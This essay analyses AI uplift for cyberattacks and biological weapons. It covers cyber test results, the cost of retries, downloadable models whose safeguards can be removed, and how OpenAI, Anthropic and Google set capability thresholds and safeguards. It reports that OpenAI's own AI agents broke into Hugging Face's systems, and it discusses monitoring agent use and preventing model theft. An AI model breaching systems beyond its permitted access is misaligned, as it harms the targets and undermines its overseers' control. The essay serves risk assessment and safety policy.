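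The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, more computing time or human guidance could improve them. The results may therefore understate what the models can do on this network, but they may still overstate what the models could do on one with a good security team.

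The missing security team matters a great deal, but it may matter less than in a physical project. Suppose such a team stopped nine out of ten of these attacks. An attacker who could run the model against ten similar companies would still expect one success, for about $1,700 in computing. A terrorist group with a single load of nuclear material could not make repeated attempts. This comparison leaves out the attacker's other expenses and risks, especially the risk that one of the nine failures leads the police to the attacker.

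A complete attack by a model does not establish its uplift, which is how much it would help a human attacker. AISI did not measure this. A skilled team might have broken into Zero Energy without AI, in which case the model would only have saved it time and money. Someone with no hacking skill would have had almost no chance alone, so the uplift could be enormous if that person could get the model without its safeguards and set it up properly. Finding out how many people could do that would require a trial with human participants.

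### Why digital bottlenecks move faster

At many steps of a cyberattack, a failed attempt uses only a little computing time, whereas a failed attempt in a laboratory uses up materials and weeks of work. An attacker can also run hundreds of attempts at once, so retries make up for a low chance of success more quickly than in a physical project, unless the attempts all fail for the same reason. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download, so an attacker could run the cheaper model about 71 times for the same money.

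Against a real network, each retry also gives the defender another chance to notice the attacker. Good monitoring can therefore make a digital step more like keeping a weapons project secret, where the first serious failure may end the project.

The ease of copying software has a larger effect. Suppose 100 groups face a step that only one of them can get past. If the step needs a laboratory skill, the other 99 must learn it themselves or bring in someone who has it, as the Soviet anthrax factory did. If the step needs a piece of software, the successful group can sell or leak it, and all 100 groups can then get past. An accurate estimate of the average group's ability from a week earlier would then be far too low.

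Once a developer publishes an AI model, users can copy it, and the developer cannot withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that the best downloadable models performed about as well on its cyber tests as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. In most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. It is uncertain whether downloadable models will match the closed models' latest jumps as quickly. If they do, safeguards on a closed model will preserve a bottleneck for months rather than years.

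Attackers also get feedback faster. Aum Shinrikyo apparently released material without knowing that it was harmless, whereas someone attacking a computer usually finds out within seconds whether a command worked. In the Zero Energy runs, the models formed hypotheses, tested them and repaired their own tools within a day or two. Researchers can also get results faster than they did from the laboratory trial with novices, which took more than a year. *RangeFactory* automatically converts existing single-flaw exercises into whole networks, and a computer can check whether an attack on one of them succeeded.

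Defenders can also restore a bottleneck quickly. When a software company fixes a flaw, every customer can install the fix, which could block an attack on thousands of networks. No comparable update could make a laboratory procedure harder everywhere at once. But a software fix protects only the organisations that install it, and the NCSC now advises dealing with flaws within hours rather than days. If AI finds flaws equally quickly for both sides, many organisations with old systems will be slower to fix them than attackers are to exploit them.

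Assessments of cyber uplift therefore go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded both trends. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC recommended treating any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. That would include the ratings from Google DeepMind and SaferAI, although their lists of steps can still be used with new test results.

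Some steps in a cyberattack change more slowly than the technical ones because they take place outside the computer. A criminal still has to turn stolen data into money and avoid arrest, and a state has to decide whether an operation is worth the risk of retaliation. These steps may become the main bottlenecks as models automate the technical work, but neither the kill chain nor AISI's ranges include them.

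## How do bottlenecks guide capability thresholds and safeguards?

Several AI companies have committed to strengthening their safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability they define in advance. Many of these thresholds describe a bottleneck that a model might remove. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model gets a "High" rating for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A "Critical" rating also requires safeguards during development.

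The table compares OpenAI's thresholds with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 for short.

| Threshold | Attacker | What the model makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating a known threat | Tools of 2021 |
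| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a threat without human help | Not stated |
| Anthropic, existing kinds of weapon (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new kinds of weapon (CB-2) | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | The whole project, from design to release | Best AI models of 2023 |
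| Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Groups with low to medium resources | Additional harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not stated | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of flaws | "Existing" bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Not stated | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or devising new kinds of attack from a goal alone | Not stated |
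| Google, cyber | Not stated | Additional harm on a severe scale from high-impact attacks | No generative AI |

Anthropic's policy lists no cyber threshold. OpenAI's threshold definitions date from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming, but OpenAI still used the 2025 definitions when it rated GPT-6 Astra in September.

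The weapons thresholds mostly consider what a model adds to what a person can already do. The cyber thresholds leave the attacker out. This makes sense for models that can carry out an attack alone, but it means the thresholds measure capability more than uplift. OpenAI also considers a model that acts without any human attacker and gets past the company's own controls.

The thresholds also cover different steps of an attack. OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's CB-1 also includes deploying it. A model that made production easy but left novices unable to deliver the product could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

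The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a new model with the tools of 2021, which will usually show more uplift than Anthropic's comparison with the AI models of 2023. Google's baseline excludes generative AI but includes improvements in everything else, so cheaper laboratory equipment would raise it. Under OpenAI's comparison, testers could mistake the benefit of cheaper equipment for uplift from the model unless they gave both groups the same equipment.

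None of these baselines shifts as new models come out, but Google does consider what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. If another company's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This is true of one release, but if five companies each reason this way about the other four, all five may release models that none would have released first. Anthropic worries about the opposite case, in which one careful company pauses and the least careful ones set the pace of development.

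### Three decisions

In July 2025 OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use a computer for its user. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the High rating a precaution. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had described its preparations in June, as its models approached the threshold.

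The best direct evidence about novices did not exist yet. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models ran that summer, and Hong and colleagues published the results in 2026. If OpenAI had waited for them, people would have used the system for months with weaker safeguards. The results would not have settled the question anyway, because the trial was too small to rule out a substantial gain.

In September 2026, Anthropic made a finer distinction in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes the model's safety tests. It found that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. For a model at CB-1, Anthropic's policy calls for filters on what users ask and receive, exemptions for trusted users, continual testing of the safeguards by trying to defeat them, and protection against theft of the model. At CB-2, these protections would have to cover a wider range of uses.

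Anthropic's CB-2 threshold requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists, so a model can help experts a great deal without reaching it. For example, a well-funded team might have a 2% chance of success alone and a 40% chance if it recruits one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. A model that raised the team's chance to 10% would make success five times as likely but would still be a poor substitute for the specialist.

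Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier version focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the revision better tracks the threat it is concerned about. The new wording is better in that it names the bottleneck, the shortage of specialists. But the model in the example would probably have counted as providing significant assistance under the earlier wording, so the revision may also have raised the threshold.

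On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and gave the model that rating as a precaution. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, after more tests. Two days later, the company released the model with stronger protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features.

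The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements. This is consistent with the framework if the new requirements were adequate, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were. The decision was quick largely because it concerned cyber. A company can test an attack on a computer network in days, so a precautionary rating for cyber need not stay precautionary for long, whereas one for biology may stay so for years.

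### When a company cannot rule out the danger

A company can add safeguards only after somebody proves that a model is dangerous, or whenever it cannot rule out the danger. Under the second rule, missing evidence counts against release instead of in favour of it. Anthropic moved to the second rule in October 2024, when it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. By late 2026 OpenAI was doing something similar. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

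The case for precaution rests partly on the size of the possible harm. Righetti valued the additional deaths from AI that passed two tests at about $100 billion a year. If safeguards cost $1 billion a year and prevented half of that harm, they would break even at a 2% chance that the model had crossed the threshold. No existing trial could show that the chance was lower. Nobody can reverse an epidemic, but a company can relax its safeguards if later evidence shows that it didn't need them.

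Precaution also gives companies a reason to test well, because they can avoid the cost of safeguards only by ruling out danger. If they added safeguards only after finding proof of danger, they could avoid that cost by testing badly.

Mistaken precautions, on the other hand, often burden legitimate researchers. Suppose a model receives a million legitimate biology questions and ten malicious ones, and a filter blocks 0.5% of the legitimate questions and 95% of the malicious ones. It will block about 5,000 legitimate questions and nine or ten malicious ones, so more than 99% of the blocked questions will be legitimate. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse, according to Axios. Exempting trusted users reduces this problem but favours researchers at institutions that a company already knows. Monitoring also uses computing power, and Constantin puts the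 overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on a discussion forum, also objects that misuse of models kept on a company's own servers is a relatively low-stakes problem, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for fraud or routine hacking, where there are many small cases to learn from, but much weaker for an epidemic, where the first successful attack could be a disaster.

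The most serious problem is that weak evidence can trigger a precautionary rating for almost any model. High scores on written biology tests are now routine. Unless companies can run better tests, every new model will get the same rating, which will no longer distinguish models that ease a bottleneck from those that merely answer questions well. Anthropic ran into this difficulty with its threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not it crossed the threshold. The decision therefore doesn't depend entirely on an uncertain yes-or-no judgement, although somebody still has to decide whether the report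 justifies releasing the model.

### How much uplift is too much?

The companies' definitions depend on words such as "meaningful", "significantly", "material" and "sufficient", and none of the weapons or cyber thresholds gives a number for the uplift. OpenAI defines severe harm as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not specify how much more likely a model must make such harm. A reader cannot tell whether raising the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.2% would be enough.

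Critics have found some thresholds and safeguard requirements unclear. Google has a lower threshold for weapons that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. A member of GovAI's staff, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that Google doesn't explain the difference between significant and severe harm, but welcomes the lower threshold because it prompts action earlier. The forum post about OpenAI calls the High cyber threshold vague and notes that AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automated their work. The post also says it is unclear how much assurance about safeguards would satisfy OpenAI.

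The lack of a number for meaningful uplift matters most when a company says that it cannot rule such uplift out. In the laboratory trial, the upper end of the 95% interval for the gain on the core tasks was 6.9 percentage points. If a company had defined meaningful uplift as a gain of ten points, the trial would have been good evidence that the models fell short of it for those novices and tasks, but a definition of five points would have left the question open. The same data can therefore support either applying a precautionary rating or not applying one, depending on the definition.

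Developers have reasons for leaving the numbers out. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. In 2024 it dropped several numerical rules, including a required safety margin between current models and the next threshold, because the science was not mature enough to predict how large the margin should be. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" while the science develops. A company also has an incentive to aim just below a fixed number, and a number tied to a particular test loses its meaning once models master the test.

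Anthropic's experience with its AI research threshold suggests that a numerical threshold still requires judgement. The company considers the threshold crossed if, among other possibilities, AI doubles the rate of progress in AI. It clarified what it meant by doubling in April 2026, revised the definition again in July to account for cases where progress would otherwise have slowed, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

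Even so, the arguments against a permanent number are weaker reasons for publishing no number at all. A company could keep a qualitative threshold and announce before each trial what result would lead it to act. For example, it could promise to apply the safeguards unless the 95% interval excluded a gain of five points for a stated group of users. Outsiders could dispute the five points, and the company could change them for the next trial.

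Such a rule would require large trials. If about 7% of novices succeed without a model, and the model makes no difference, a trial would need roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of excluding a five-percentage-point gain. That is five times as many as the laboratory trial had. A company that found this too expensive would at least have to say so, and would then be applying safeguards because of a known limit on the evidence.

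Anthropic recognises that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks outside bodies should eventually judge developers' arguments, and its policy provides for external reviewers to comment publicly on its risk reports. Outside review would make vague words less of a problem if reviewers were free to disagree with the company about what counts as "significant".

### Where safeguards do most good

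A safeguard works best at a step that every attack route requires and that the new tool does not make easier. The product rule treats all steps alike, but attackers can avoid some safeguards by taking another route, and the tool can undo others.

The group in the earlier example can either make its product or try to steal it, with a 30% chance of stealing it successfully. If a tool raises its chance of making the product to 80%, its chance of completing the project is 17.3%. Controls on production can lower that to 6.5%, which is the group's overall chance when making the product is only as likely to succeed as stealing it. Tighter production controls don't help beyond that point because the group can steal the product instead. Tighter controls on delivery would still help, since the group has to deliver the product whether it makes it or steals it.

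A tool can also undo a safeguard directly, such as when a model supplies instructions that defenders relied on being hard to find. Controls on physical supplies will usually last longer, because a chatbot cannot provide the supplies themselves.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders is a control of this kind. Laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and companies that screen check whether the requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening is meant to protect the step from digital design to physical product, which the National Academies called a significant bottleneck. An attacker who gets better advice from a model still needs the DNA. However, screening does not cover every route to a biological weapon, since someone might obtain an existing organism.

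American policy on screening has relied on research funding. A 2024 White House framework would have required researchers with federal money to buy only from sellers that screen. In May 2025, an executive order on the safety of biological research told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Neither document was a law binding every seller and customer. By the reasoning above, this is a serious weakness, because an attacker is unlikely to depend on a federal research grant. The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed expected that a legal requirement to screen, combined with strong safeguards on AI models, would undo most of the increase in risk from AI.

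Combining refusals with controls on physical steps matters because refusing to help an attacker removes only the model's uplift. The attacker can still do whatever they could have done without the model. A control on a physical step can reduce the danger below that baseline, but it leaves any uplift the model gives at other steps.

Suppose 1,000 groups each have a 17.3% chance of success with a model's help and a 1.08% chance without it. If they all get help, about 173 succeed. If instead a fifth of them use a model with no safeguards, and the rest use one whose safeguards stop 95% of them from getting help, about 50 succeed. Raising that 95% to 99% reduces the number of successes only to 44. A control that halved the chance of success at a step every group must complete would instead reduce the 50 to 25.

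Adding layers of protection in the same place does not help against groups that use another model. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse: access limits, real-time filters, later review of suspicious activity, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways of defeating the safeguards. Each layer can catch what the previous one missed, but someone who steals the model or uses a competitor's avoids all four. After its own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI similarly concluded that it should not rely only on keeping models in isolated environments. It now also monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

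Protecting a model against theft is costly, and developers use their threat models to decide how much protection is enough. Google recommends a security level just above the second on RAND's scale because it considers the groups that would gain the most help with weapons unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025 when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to withstand. In its biological threat model, large numbers of users would have to get past the safeguards, and it thought they were more likely to do so by finding a way to make the model answer than by stealing it.

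This reasoning works if the thief and the attacker are the same person. But a capable group could steal a model and publish it, and the amateurs could then use it without getting past the company's security. Google mentions the danger of leaks when it explains the security level, yet it chooses the level mainly by how well the eventual attackers could steal. A fuller assessment would treat theft as a separate step and consider who might carry it out for the attackers.
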